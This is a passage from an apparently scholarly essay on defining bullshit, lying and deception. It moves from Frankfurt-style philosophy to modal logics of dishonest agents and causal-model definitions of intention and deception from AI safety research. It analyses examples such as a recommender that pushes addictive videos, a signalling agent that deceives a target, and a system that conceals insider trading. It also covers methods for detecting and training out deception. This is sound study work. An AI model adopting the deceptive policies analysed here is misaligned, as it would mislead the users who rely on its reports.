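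The test gives mixed results on the earlier counterexamples. It correctly excludes the ambitious scientist and the ordinary exam student, who would change what they say if they came to believe it was false, because a false claim would not get them the prize or the grade. It still counts the creationist, the philosophy student who writes what the teacher wants, and Bob as bullshitters, because they would say the same thing for the same reasons whether they believed it true or false. That seems acceptable, since these three really are unconcerned with whether what they say is true, even if their unconcern is harmless. But when applied only to their words, the test does not count Carson's politician or the menu's writer as bullshitters, because they would not have said those things had they believed them false. If indifference means not being guided by one's own beliefs about what one says,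 these two are not indifferent. Anyone who still wants to call them bullshitters needs another ground, such as the politician's evasion or the menu's inflated language.

The table shows whether the speaker is bullshitting according to each account or, in the two rows about texts, whether the statement is bullshit. The verdict on Louise in the last row assumes that she would have wanted only the sale even if she had believed what she said. The verdict on Jerry assumes that he would have had a different reason for mentioning the engagement if it had been real.

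| What makes it bullshit | Jerry | The children | The orator | Louise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker does not value truth for its own sake | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No one could make the text clear | No | No | No | No |
| The claim seems interesting until someone checks it | No | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
| The speaker is after an impression that the speech does not justify | No | No | Probably | No |
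| The speaker does not care about answering the question (2017) | No | No | Yes | No |
| The speaker is not aiming to be believed, or has no opinion | No | No | Yes | No |
| The speaker would say the same words either way | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The speaker would say the same words either way, for the same reasons (2025) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

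## Bullshit in logics of belief and intention

Logicians and computer scientists began studying bullshit through their work on software agents, which are programs that negotiate, trade or exchange information. The standard languages for such exchanges assume that an agent asserts only what it believes. This assumption is unrealistic in a market where agents can gain by misleading each other, so researchers looked for exact definitions of the ways an agent might be insincere. They defined bullshit using Frankfurt's remark that Pascal's statement rests neither on a belief that it is true nor on a belief that it is false. This remark is easy to write as a formula, but the formulas leave out his claim that indifference is the essence of bullshit, which is much harder to formalise.

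### The adviser who charges by the hour

The first formal definition of bullshit, according to Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, came in 2009 from the computer scientist Martin Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*. Write Kp for "the speaker knows that p", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". The definitions are then:

- Lie: the speaker says p ∧ K¬p
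- Bullshit: the speaker says p ∧ ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p

A liar knows that the statement is false, while a bullshitter does not know whether it is true. For simplicity, Caminada leaves out the intention to be believed.

Using knowledge in these formulas causes a problem, because in the standard logic of knowledge a person can know only what is true. Sartre's Ibbieta could not know that his statement about the cemetery was false, because it was true, but he did not know that it was true either. Under these formulas, he was bullshitting, not lying. The same applies to a seller who sincerely but wrongly says that a kettle is good.

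Later in the paper, Caminada replaces knowledge with a weaker requirement, belief that a person can defend in argument, which makes bullshit a matter of degree. For example, Alex and Bob both think that a bank is about to fail because of its mortgage investments. Bob has heard the finance minister promise to rescue the bank, but knows that the state cannot afford to. Bob can therefore answer the objection that the state will rescue the bank, and Alex cannot, so Caminada regards Alex's claim as more bullshit than Bob's. This is closer to Briciu's view that bullshitters neglect evidence than to Frankfurt's view that they are indifferent to truth, because Alex may care a great deal about whether the bank is safe.

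Caminada also tries to explain why people bullshit, using the example of a financial adviser. An adviser who earns commission on the products clients buy has a reason to make them believe that particular products are good, either by lying or, more probably, by misleading them with carefully selected truths. (Caminada reserves the word "deception" for this second method.) If clients pay by the hour instead, the adviser gains nothing by favouring one product over another. But clients usually can't judge the quality of the advice, and real expertise is hard to acquire, so the adviser has a reason to seem knowledgeable without being so. Caminada says that an adviser who happens to know the truth "might as well" tell it, but one who doesn't will give advice that sounds expert.

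Clients can defend themselves by asking about a subject they know well. The adviser's best response is to learn what clients are likely to believe, which may differ from what is true. Caminada mentions a magazine that wrongly quoted "may you live in interesting times" as a Chinese saying. Most of the magazine's Western readers think it is one, so the mistake did the magazine little harm. An adviser also has a reason to repeat the consensus, because someone who is wrong along with everyone else can say that nobody could have known.

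The two ways of paying the adviser create different motives but do not determine which formula applies. An adviser on commission may recommend a product they have never studied, which is bullshit on Caminada's definition. An adviser who charges by the hour and tells clients the truth is not bullshitting, even if they are as keen to seem an expert as an adviser who invents an answer.

### Belief, intention and communication

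Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, replaced knowledge with belief and added intention and communication. If the speaker is agent 1 and the hearer is agent 2, their operators are:

- B₁p: the speaker believes p.
- I₁p: the speaker intends p.
- C₁₂p: the speaker communicates p to the hearer, in words or otherwise.

Operators can be combined, so I₁B₂p means that the speaker intends the hearer to believe p. The operators are defined using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. B₁p is true if p holds in every world compatible with the speaker's beliefs, and the other two operators work in the same way. The logic assumes that beliefs are consistent, so nobody believes both p and ¬p. It also assumes that someone who believes p believes that they believe it, and that someone who does not believe p believes that they do not believe it.

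The main definitions are:

- Sincere communication: C₁₂p ∧ B₁p
- Lie: C₁₂p ∧ B₁¬p ∧ I₁B₂p
- Bullshit: C₁₂p ∧ ¬B₁p ∧ ¬B₁¬p
- Intentional bullshit: C₁₂p ∧ ¬B₁p ∧ ¬B₁¬p ∧ I₁B₂p

The second line is the traditional definition of lying. Ibbieta is now a liar, because only his belief matters, and a seller who makes an honest mistake is sincere. Sakama and colleagues' example of plain bullshit is the hourly consultant, who recommends buying stocks without any view on whether that is wise. The consultant does not mind whether the client is convinced, as long as the client thinks the advice comes from an expert. Their example of intentional bullshit is a salesperson on commission who knows nothing about a product but wants the client to believe it is of high quality. Praise from the kettle seller with no opinion is intentional bullshit if the seller intends the customer to believe it, and plain bullshit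 otherwise.

Other logicians had similar formulas. Barry O'Neill's earlier notion of "talking through one's hat" requires only that the speaker does not believe the statement, so it includes lies. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), van Ditmarsch uses the condition that the speaker believes neither p nor ¬p, but calls this bluffing and deliberately leaves out intention. Sakama and colleagues point out that Frankfurt distinguished bluffing from bullshit because a bluffer typically tries to convey something false.

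### What follows from the definitions

A speaker who communicates p and intends the hearer to believe it believes p, believes ¬p or believes neither. Sakama and colleagues prove that every such statement is therefore exactly one of three things: sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit. This fits Frankfurt's 1986 essay, but he later conceded that an advertiser who knows an unwelcome truth may be lying and bullshitting at once, whereas in this logic that advertiser is only lying.

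Sakama and colleagues also prove that nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs. Suppose a consultant with no opinion about some shares says "I believe these shares will rise." The logic assumes that people who lack a belief believe that they lack it, so the consultant believes the statement is false. The statement is therefore a lie if the consultant intends the client to accept it. If the consultant had said only "These shares will rise", it would have been bullshit, because the consultant has no opinion about whether they will.

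Frankfurt ends his essay with nearly the opposite conclusion. He denies that the truth about oneself is especially easy to know, and says that to this extent "sincerity itself is bullshit". He seems right that people can be unsure what they believe. A politician who declares a deep faith in some policy may never have asked whether the faith is real. It is odd for a definition of bullshit to exclude this case.

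Speech-act theorists often assume that communicating p also communicates that one believes p. Suppose they are right, and the consultant says only that the shares will rise, intending the client to think that the consultant believes it. The consultant is then bullshitting about the shares and, by the same reasoning, lying about a belief. Frankfurt would probably not accept this, since he held that someone who falsely claims to have twenty dollars makes no statement about their own beliefs.

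Two bullshit statements can also together be a lie. Suppose a seller knows that one of two kettles leaks but not which one, and tells a customer that the red kettle is sound and that the blue kettle is sound. Each claim is bullshit because the seller has no opinion about whether it is true, but the seller believes that at least one of them is false. In this logic, communicating two statements amounts to communicating their conjunction, so a seller who intends the customer to believe both is lying about the conjunction.

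Sakama and colleagues add maxims for dishonest agents, including one never to lie if bullshit would achieve the same objective. They reason that a liar gets someone to believe what the liar thinks is false, while a bullshitter's claim may be true for all the bullshitter knows. They also cite Frankfurt's observation that people tolerate bullshit more readily than lies. In practice, the maxim has the awkward result that an agent who expects to need a claim has a reason not to check it, because checking might convince the agent that the claim is false, and making it would then be a forbidden lie.

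### When bullshit deceives

In this framework, lying and bullshitting depend only on the speaker, whereas deceiving also depends on what happens to the hearer. Sakama and colleagues therefore add a causal connective. The formula p ⇒ q means that q is a consequence of p, and it can be true only if p and q are both true. They define deception by bullshitting as:

(the speaker intentionally bullshits that p) ⇒ B₂p

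If the hearer is not convinced, the speaker has only attempted to deceive. Plain bullshit does not even count as an attempt. So the consultant who does not care whether the client believes in the stocks does not deceive the client about them, even if the client comes to believe in them.

This formula, which the paper offers as an informal sketch, does not require p to be false, although Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing a false belief. Under the formula, a seller with no opinion who convinces a customer that a good kettle is good would therefore be deceiving the customer. Adding ¬p fixes this, and the formula then classifies the uninformed seller the same way as Carson's definition of deceiving.

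The logic can also describe bullshit "with an objective", in which the speaker intends the hearer to believe some other proposition q, does not think the hearer believes it yet, and thinks the hearer will see p as implying q. For the hourly consultant, q might be that the consultant is an expert. But the objective must always be for the hearer to believe something. In the paper's example of a salesperson, even the aim of making a sale is represented as the aim that the customer believe a proposition labelled "buy". This is an awkward way to describe a seller who wants only the money and does not care what the customer thinks.

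### Ignorance and indifference

The condition ¬B₁p ∧ ¬B₁¬p means that the speaker believes neither p nor not-p, which is a kind of ignorance. But indifference concerns whether the speaker would say something different if their beliefs changed. The table compares three sellers who praise every kettle, whatever they think of it, with a quiz contestant who is guessing.

| Speaker | Belief about the statement | Would say the same if they believed it false? | Verdict in the logic |
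|---|---|---|---|
| Seller who knows the kettle leaks | False | Yes | Lie |
| Seller who has never looked at the kettle | None | Yes | Bullshit |
| Seller who thinks the kettle is good | True | Yes | Sincere |
| Quiz contestant who guesses | None | No | Bullshit |

The verdicts on the sellers assume that each intends the customer to believe the praise. The three sellers have the same attitude to the truth, but the logic puts them in three different categories. It puts the contestant in the same category as the second seller, although the contestant is trying hard to be right and would have given a different answer if it had seemed more likely.

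Requiring the speaker to intend to be believed excludes the contestant, who does not expect to convince the quizmaster, but not a passer-by who gives a stranger their best guess about the way to the station and hopes the stranger will follow it. Another possible requirement is that the speaker intends the hearer to think the speaker believes p. Sakama and colleagues mention a version of intentional bullshit along these lines. This excludes guesses that everybody recognises as guesses. A passer-by who hides their uncertainty would still be bullshitting, which may be the right verdict, but not because they are indifferent to where the station is. Part of the difficulty is that belief in this logic is all or nothing, so someone who is fairly confident may have no belief.

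Caminada's hourly adviser is a harder case. Suppose the adviser knows nothing and makes up a recommendation, but would tell the truth if they knew it. They would not have made the recommendation if they had believed it to be bad, so they are not indifferent by Stokke and Fallis's 2025 test, which requires that the speaker would say the same thing even while disbelieving it. Many people would still call the adviser a bullshitter for not bothering to find out. This may be a reason to doubt that the test captures every kind of bullshit, but it also shows that even the standard example of the ignorant bullshitter need not be indifferent in this sense.

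Expressing indifference to truth requires a conditional about what the speaker *would* have said with a different belief, and neither the original logic nor the extension for deception contains one. The condition "if B₁p then C₁₂p, and if B₁¬p then C₁₂p" is too weak, because in ordinary logic an if-then statement is true whenever its second part is true. Anyone who communicates p would meet it, including a scrupulous speaker. Replacing "if-then" with the causal connective does not work either, because p ⇒ q requires p to be true, so the speaker would have to believe both p and ¬p.

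Sakama and colleagues mention that Isaac and Bridewell have a separate category, "pandering", for speakers who do not care whether what they say is true but may know whether it is. Isaac and Bridewell's framework is for detecting the motives behind dishonest speech and does not rest on a formal logic.

### From formulas to agents

Heidenreich considers the formulas for bullshit fairly accurate, but doubts that designers can easily use them, because real agents seldom contain such operators. In one alternative in the review, also by Sakama, an agent wants to argue for a conclusion that does not follow from its stored knowledge. It can ignore some of that knowledge and add statements that it disbelieves or has no opinion about. The agent is lying if its knowledge contradicts any added statement, and bullshitting if its knowledge neither confirms nor contradicts any of them. Its order of preference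 is telling the truth, withholding information, bullshitting, then lying. Like the kettle seller, it has settled on its conclusion in advance, but unlike Frankfurt's bullshitter, it consults its knowledge before deciding how to argue.

The three categories have remained in use. *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2018) carried them over into languages for programming agents, and *The Triangles of Dishonesty* (Sarkadi and Lewis, 2024) modelled how they evolve in societies of agents. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) still defines bullshit as saying something while believing neither it nor its negation. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues acknowledge that their program cannot represent this, because it treats as false anything the agent's beliefs do not support. It would therefore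 classify a seller with no opinion as a liar, whether the kettle was good or bad.

An agent's intentions can be looked up if a programmer has stored them explicitly, but for other speakers, the logic of Sakama and colleagues provides no way to find out what they intend. Intention is a primitive in this logic, so a model stipulates which worlds fit the speaker's intentions, much as it does for beliefs. Suppose two sellers know nothing about the kettle, use the same words and expect the customer to believe them. One intends the customer to believe the claim, while the other merely foresees this and aims at the sale. Only the first is an intentional bullshitter who can deceive the customer about the kettle, but the logic does not connect this difference to anything the sellers do or would do.

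The intention operator also implies, implausibly, that an agent who intends something intends everything that logically follows from it. For example, a seller who intends to replace a customer's broken kettle must also intend that the customer has a broken kettle. Causal models define intention by what the agent would have chosen if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway, rather than taking it as a primitive.

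## How causal models define intention, belief and deception

Defining intention by what an agent would have chosen in other circumstances requires a model in which we can change one fact and work out what else would change. Causal models allow this because they consist of variables and rules for how each variable depends on others. Researchers who study the incentives of machine-learning systems have added decisions and goals to these models and used them to define intention, belief and deception without assuming that the agent has a human mind.

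### Variables, policies and settings

Most of this work uses a type of model that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) set out in *Agent Incentives*. These models have three types of variable. Chance variables, usually drawn as circles, are facts about the world. Decision variables, usually squares, are the agent's choices, and utility variables, usually diamonds, measure how well things go for the agent. An arrow into a chance or utility variable comes from a variable that affects it, and an arrow into a decision comes from a variable the agent observes before choosing.

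*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that recommends videos. A user likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the system knows which. It can recommend a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that matches their taste and anything addictive, and the system gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. In the diagram, arrows run from the user's taste to the recommendation, from both taste and recommendation to whether the user watches, and from whether the user watches to the utility.

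All the randomness in such a model comes from background variables, and a *setting* assigns a value to each of them. In the example, the user likes comedy in one setting and drama in the other. Every chance or utility variable has a function that determines its value from the variables that affect it. A decision has no function until the agent adopts a *policy*, which is a rule for what to do given what it observes. The policy and the setting together determine the value of every variable. A policy's expected utility is its average utility over the settings. A policy that matches the user's taste has an expected utility of 1, and so does one that always recommends something addictive. Always recommending a comedy has an expected utility of 0.5, because users who like drama do not watch.

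An *intervention* replaces the function for one or more variables and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For example, we can make the user immune to addictive videos, so that always recommending them scores 0. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), who extended these models to several agents in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, distinguish interventions made before the agents choose their policies from those made after. If the recommender learns that the user is immune before choosing its policy, it can switch to matching the user's taste, but if it has already chosen, it carries on as before.

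*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats this capacity to adapt as distinctive of agents. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is a borderline case. It would not adapt if someone altered the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. So the thermostat is an agent only if we include the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most policies learned by reinforcement learning, since these stay fixed once training ends.

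### The reasons for a choice

Ward and colleagues start with an informal test, under which an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want to burn the garage down, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to burn it down if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would.

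The test also counts the means to an end as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to acquire beans, work the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off. If someone else were certain to supply the beans, a plan that skipped that step would be just as good, so the robot intends to acquire them. The same reasoning applies to the other steps.

When an agent has several reasons, though, no single one may pass the test. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. If each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs her 3, no single benefit would be enough to make her donate, but all three together make donating worth 6 − 3 = 3. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she donated, keeping the money would be worth only 2, so she would still donate. The informal test therefore implies, wrongly, that she intends none of the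 three. If two benefits were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 4 and she would not donate.

Ward and colleagues therefore allow an intended outcome to be part of a larger set of outcomes, as long as guaranteeing the whole set would make another action as good as the chosen one and guaranteeing only part of it would not. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to a pair that meets these conditions. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but she does not intend this, because adding it to a pair makes no difference to her choice.

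A definition of intention also has to exclude outcomes that the agent wanted but that happened by chance. For example, a spy in an enemy navy might send false signals to lead submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine heads for a minefield at random, the spy welcomes this but did not intentionally cause it. The definition therefore has to specify both the outcome and the settings in which the agent intends it.

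### The formal definition

The full definition, which Ward and colleagues number Definition 6, compares the agent's actual policy π with a *reference policy* π̂ that it could have followed instead. An agent intentionally causes the outcomes of some variables O in a setting e if all of the following hold:

- There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and each variable in Y has its own set of settings. The setting e is in the set for every variable in O.
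- For some reference policy π̂, EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂ with Y fixed), where EU is expected utility. "With Y fixed" means that, in its chosen settings, each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π.
- The inequality fails if we remove anything from Y or from any of the sets of settings.

The inequality formalizes the informal test. Its left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what the agent would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y were going to happen anyway. If the alternative is then at least as good, bringing about those outcomes was the agent's reason for preferring π. The last condition, minimality, excludes side effects such as the mailing list and accidents such as the lost signal.

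We can apply this to a recommender that always chooses addictive videos, with "always comedy" as the reference policy. The recommender's actual policy scores 1 and "always comedy" scores 0.5. If users who like drama were certain to watch whatever the system recommended, "always comedy" would also score 1. The system therefore intentionally causes the user to watch when the user likes drama. It does not do so when the user likes comedy, since that user would have watched under "always comedy" too. With "always drama" as the reference policy, the system intentionally causes the user to watch only when the user likes comedy.

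Now suppose the reference policy is the helpful one that matches the user's taste. It already scores 1, so the inequality holds with nothing fixed, and minimality then excludes every outcome. Ward and colleagues say that the addictive policy intentionally causes the user to watch, but this is not true relative to the helpful policy. That is reasonable if we think of an intention as a reason for choosing one thing *rather than* another. Wanting the user to watch explains why the system does not recommend comedies to everyone, but not why it prefers addictive videos to ones the user likes, since both get the user to watch.

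*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) introduces the idea of a reference set, and Ward and colleagues adapt its account. In one of its examples, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, take another that pays the same and pleases his parents, or not work. He values the money at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3 and pleasing his parents at 2, and working subtracts 1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, for a total value of 7.

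Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because not working would be as good as the job only if he got both anyway, which would make it worth 8. Compared with the other job, which is worth 6, he intends only to impress her, because either job would bring in the money. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set should often contain the default action or whatever society regards as the moral choice, but they accept that people may disagree about this.

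Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on how finely the modeller divides up a chain of causes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will then get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each to her and the effort of studying subtracts 1, so studying is worth 19. If the job were guaranteed, she would still study, since without the grades she would have only 10. If the grades were guaranteed, she would stop, because they would bring the job too and give her 20 without studying. Minimality then implies that she intends the grades but not the job, although she wants both equally. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same consequence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. Guaranteeing that feeling does not bring the job, so the feeling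 and the job together form a minimal set, and the job counts as intended.

### What an agent cannot intend

Ward and colleagues prove that if an outcome in some setting would be the same under every policy, the agent does not intentionally cause it with any policy (Corollary 8). Suppose that the user sometimes falls asleep with the video running, which gives the recommender a high utility. If nothing the system does affects whether the user falls asleep, it does not intend this outcome, however much it benefits. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition, of intending to *bring about* a particular outcome, selects the best outcome that the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues point out that this definition wrongly implies that the system intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, and does not intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations bring about.

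The corollary follows from a more general theorem that an agent's decision is an actual cause of anything the agent intentionally causes. The model here represents the agent's beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, running over the pedestrian has no effect on his uncle, so he does not kill his uncle intentionally.

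By Theorem 10, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision to that outcome and from there to the agent's utility. In the diagram of Bob's fire, arrows lead from his decision to both the insurance payment and Alice's car, but only the payment has an arrow to his utility. The diagram alone therefore shows that he did not intend to destroy the car.

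Conversely, if a variable does lie on such a path, Theorem 11 guarantees only that *some* choice of functions and probabilities would make its outcome intentional. An agent may be able to affect a variable that matters to it and still have chosen its policy for other reasons. Everitt and colleagues had found the same path condition for an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent could gain or lose by influencing a variable. Ward and colleagues take this match as evidence that their definition captures instrumental goals, which agents pursue as means to something else.

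### Reading intentions from behaviour

Definition 6 requires us to know the agent's utility and beliefs, and for most machine-learning systems we know neither. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, Definition 13, which uses a model of the agent's actual environment. This definition treats the agent as a function that returns a policy for every intervention on the environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome, possibly along with others, in the relevant settings would lead it to adopt a different policy. The same minimality requirement applies.

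According to Theorem 14, the two definitions agree if the agent meets two conditions. First, it must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention. Second, it must depart from the reference policy only when it gains by doing so. Without the second condition, an agent might keep its old policy even after the guarantee made the reference policy equally good, and we would miss an intention it had.

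Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of what generates its data. Few real systems are robustly optimal, but it is reasonable to suppose that a very adaptable one has roughly the right model. But *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent can pursue immediate results optimally without having learned how its actions change the state of the world.

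The behavioural definition is also broad, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it may attribute intentions to anything that adapts. A system that changed its behaviour erratically whenever its environment changed would seem to have many different intentions. It therefore makes sense to apply the definition only to systems we can already describe fairly well as pursuing a goal.

Ward and colleagues apply their definition of intention to GPT-4 and to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In the standard levels the coin is always at the far right, and an agent trained on them runs to the right-hand end even if researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, on its own, a sufficient reason for this agent's policy. An agent trained with coins in many different places does not head for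 the end when the coin is right in front of it, so that agent did intend to get the coin.

This conclusion depends on attributing intentions to the finished agent. The researchers moved the coin after training ended. If the agent had received the coin's reward during training regardless of what it did, it would presumably not have learned to run to the right. On the view of Kenton and colleagues, the training process and the agent together can therefore have aimed at the coin even though the finished agent does not. The same ambiguity arises for any system whose designers or training selected its behaviour for an effect that the system itself does not track.

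### Belief and deception

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception from earlier work by Ward and others. It relies on a behavioural account of belief. An agent believes a proposition φ if:

1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true; and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

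For example, someone who leaves home without an umbrella believes that it will stay dry if a reliable forecast of sun would not have changed their decision but a reliable forecast of rain would have. If they never carry an umbrella, leaving it at home does not show that they believe anything about the weather. On this account, a belief is always relative to a decision. It does not require certainty, so the person may still think there is some chance of rain.

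An agent S then deceives an agent T about φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false; and
3. S does not believe φ.

The last condition is the same as in Carson's philosophical definition, which counts people with no opinion as possible deceivers. The first condition differs because Carson requires the deceiver to intentionally cause the false belief, while here S must intentionally cause T's decision, and T's false belief is a separate condition. The difference is smaller than it seems, since T counts as having the belief partly because of that decision.

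### A war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which it is. The signaller either defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, and another 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

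In the outcome that Sahbane and colleagues consider, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. Neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. Since nine signallers in ten are strong, the target's expected utility is 0.9 if it leaves a defender alone and 0.1 if it attacks one. The table shows how the signaller fares against this target. The signaller's honest policy is to defend if strong and retreat if weak.

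| Signaller's policy | Utility if strong | Utility if weak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, with "no attack" guaranteed when weak | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Always defending has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, compared with 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 for the honest policy. A weak signaller would rather retreat, but retreating reveals its weakness and the target then attacks. If the target were certain not to attack a weak signaller, the honest policy would have an expected utility of 3.0, which is more than 2.9. The inequality in Definition 6 therefore holds when the target's decision is fixed in the weak setting. It fails when nothing is fixed, because 2.9 is more than 2.8, so the set containing only the weak setting is minimal. Relative to the honest policy, the signaller intentionally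 causes the target not to attack when it is weak, but not when it is strong, because the honest policy would also have it defend then.

The comparison has to be with the honest policy. If the reference policy were "always retreat", a guarantee that the target would never attack would raise its score only to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, which is still less than 2.9 because a strong signaller likes defending for its own sake. The guarantee would therefore not be enough to make the signaller switch to that policy.

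When the signaller is weak, the target meets the conditions for falsely believing that the signaller is strong. It does not attack, just as it would not have attacked if it had observed strength, and it would have attacked if it had observed weakness. But the target has not learned this from the signal. A signaller that always defends reveals nothing about its type, and the target still thinks there is a one in ten chance that the signaller is weak. The signaller causes the target's decision by withholding the retreat that would have revealed its weakness.

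The remaining condition is that the signaller does not itself believe that it is strong. On the behavioural definition, it would believe this only if it acted differently on observing that it was weak. It defends in both cases, so it does not believe that it is strong, and all three conditions for deception hold. (Sahbane and colleagues write that the signaller does not believe it is *weak*. This seems to be a slip, although it is also true, because the signaller does not respond to its type at all.) The paper's example of deception is therefore a policy that is indifferent to the truth, since the signaller sends the same signal whether it is strong or weak. It deceives the target in the one case in ten when the signal is misleading, just as praise for every kettle misleads only the customers who pick up a bad one.

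The signaller's *reasons* for defending are not quite the same in both cases. When it is strong, it would defend even without the danger of an attack, but when it is weak, that danger is its only reason. Similarly, Jerry would have mentioned dinner with his mother for a different reason if it had been true. So the signaller is indifferent judged only by what it does, but perhaps not by Stokke and Fallis's 2025 test, which also depends on its reasons.

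It is also strange to say that the signaller has no belief about its own type, since the game specifies that the signaller observes its type. A weak signaller surely doesn't believe it is strong, but the definition gives an odd reason for this, and implies that a strong signaller doesn't believe it is strong either. This causes no problem in the game, because nobody is deceived when the signaller is strong. But it shows that an agent can meet the third condition, not believing φ, either because it knows φ is false or because φ makes no difference to what it does.

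In another game in the same paper, the deceiver's report depends on the truth. The target has to guess a number from 0 to 2 that only the signaller can see. Usually the signaller wants the guess to be right, but one time in ten it gains more if the guess is one step too high, counting 0 as the step after 2. In those cases it deliberately reports a wrong number, and it has to know the true number to lead the target to the wrong guess it wants. The definition counts both this signaller and the one that always defends as deceivers.

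Because these games are small, Sahbane and colleagues could write a program that checks the three conditions in every setting. They used it during training to reject any policy that was deceptive relative to a known safe one, and in both games the signaller learned the best honest policy. The researchers also tried training the signaller as though its signal had no effect on the target's decision. This produced honesty in the war game, but in the guessing game the signaller learned nothing, because it could gain only by influencing the target. Both players share the same model of the game, which is often unrealistic. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) has since extended diagrams of this kind to agents that disagree about what game they are playing or what the others believe.

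### Indifference without an aim

The war game does not imply that every indifferent signal is deceptive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses two coins. One determines whether it trades on insider information, and the other determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, which looks like deception. But nothing in the system selects the false report because of its effect on the user. The coins would fall the same way even if the user were guaranteed to take no action, so the system does not behaviourally intend anything. The system's report does not depend on the truth, and neither does the behaviour of the signaller that always defends, but the signaller defends *because* this prevents an attack.

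Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit is stricter than the three conditions. It requires the system to misrepresent information it has, intending both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. A weak signaller has the relevant information and the objective, but it is less clear whether it intends to mislead the target. The calculation above shows only that it intends to avoid an attack.

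A small change to the third condition would reverse the conclusion about the war game. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate the definition for algorithms and require that the algorithm "does not operate as though φ is true". They mean that it would behave differently if φ were true. A weak signaller that always defends would behave the same way if it were strong, so on this reading it does not deceive the target.

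Starace and colleagues probably did not want this result. They say that if an agent does not respond to whether a proposition is true, we cannot identify its belief from its behaviour, but that is hardly a reason to treat the agent as sincere. They also hold developers responsible for an algorithm that promotes a claim without representing it as true. On their explanation of the third condition, however, a developer could avoid building a deceptive algorithm by making it give every user the same reassurance, whether or not it is true.

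## Whether a speaker who aims only at an effect deceives

Suppose six in ten kettles in a shop are good and the rest are bad. The seller sees whether a customer has picked up a good one, and either praises the kettle or warns against it. The customer cannot tell good kettles from bad, trusts the seller, and buys the kettle if and only if she praises it. The seller gains 1 from each sale and cares about nothing else. This example and its calculations apply the causal definitions of intention, belief and deception to the kind of speaker Frankfurt described, and do not come from the literature.

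In the diagram, arrows run from the kettle's quality to the seller's statement, then to the customer's decision, and then to the seller's gain. The seller praises every kettle because this earns her the most, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0 per customer. Honesty earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, because customers don't buy the bad kettles. Praising only the bad kettles earns 0.4, and always warning earns nothing.

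### Four customers in ten

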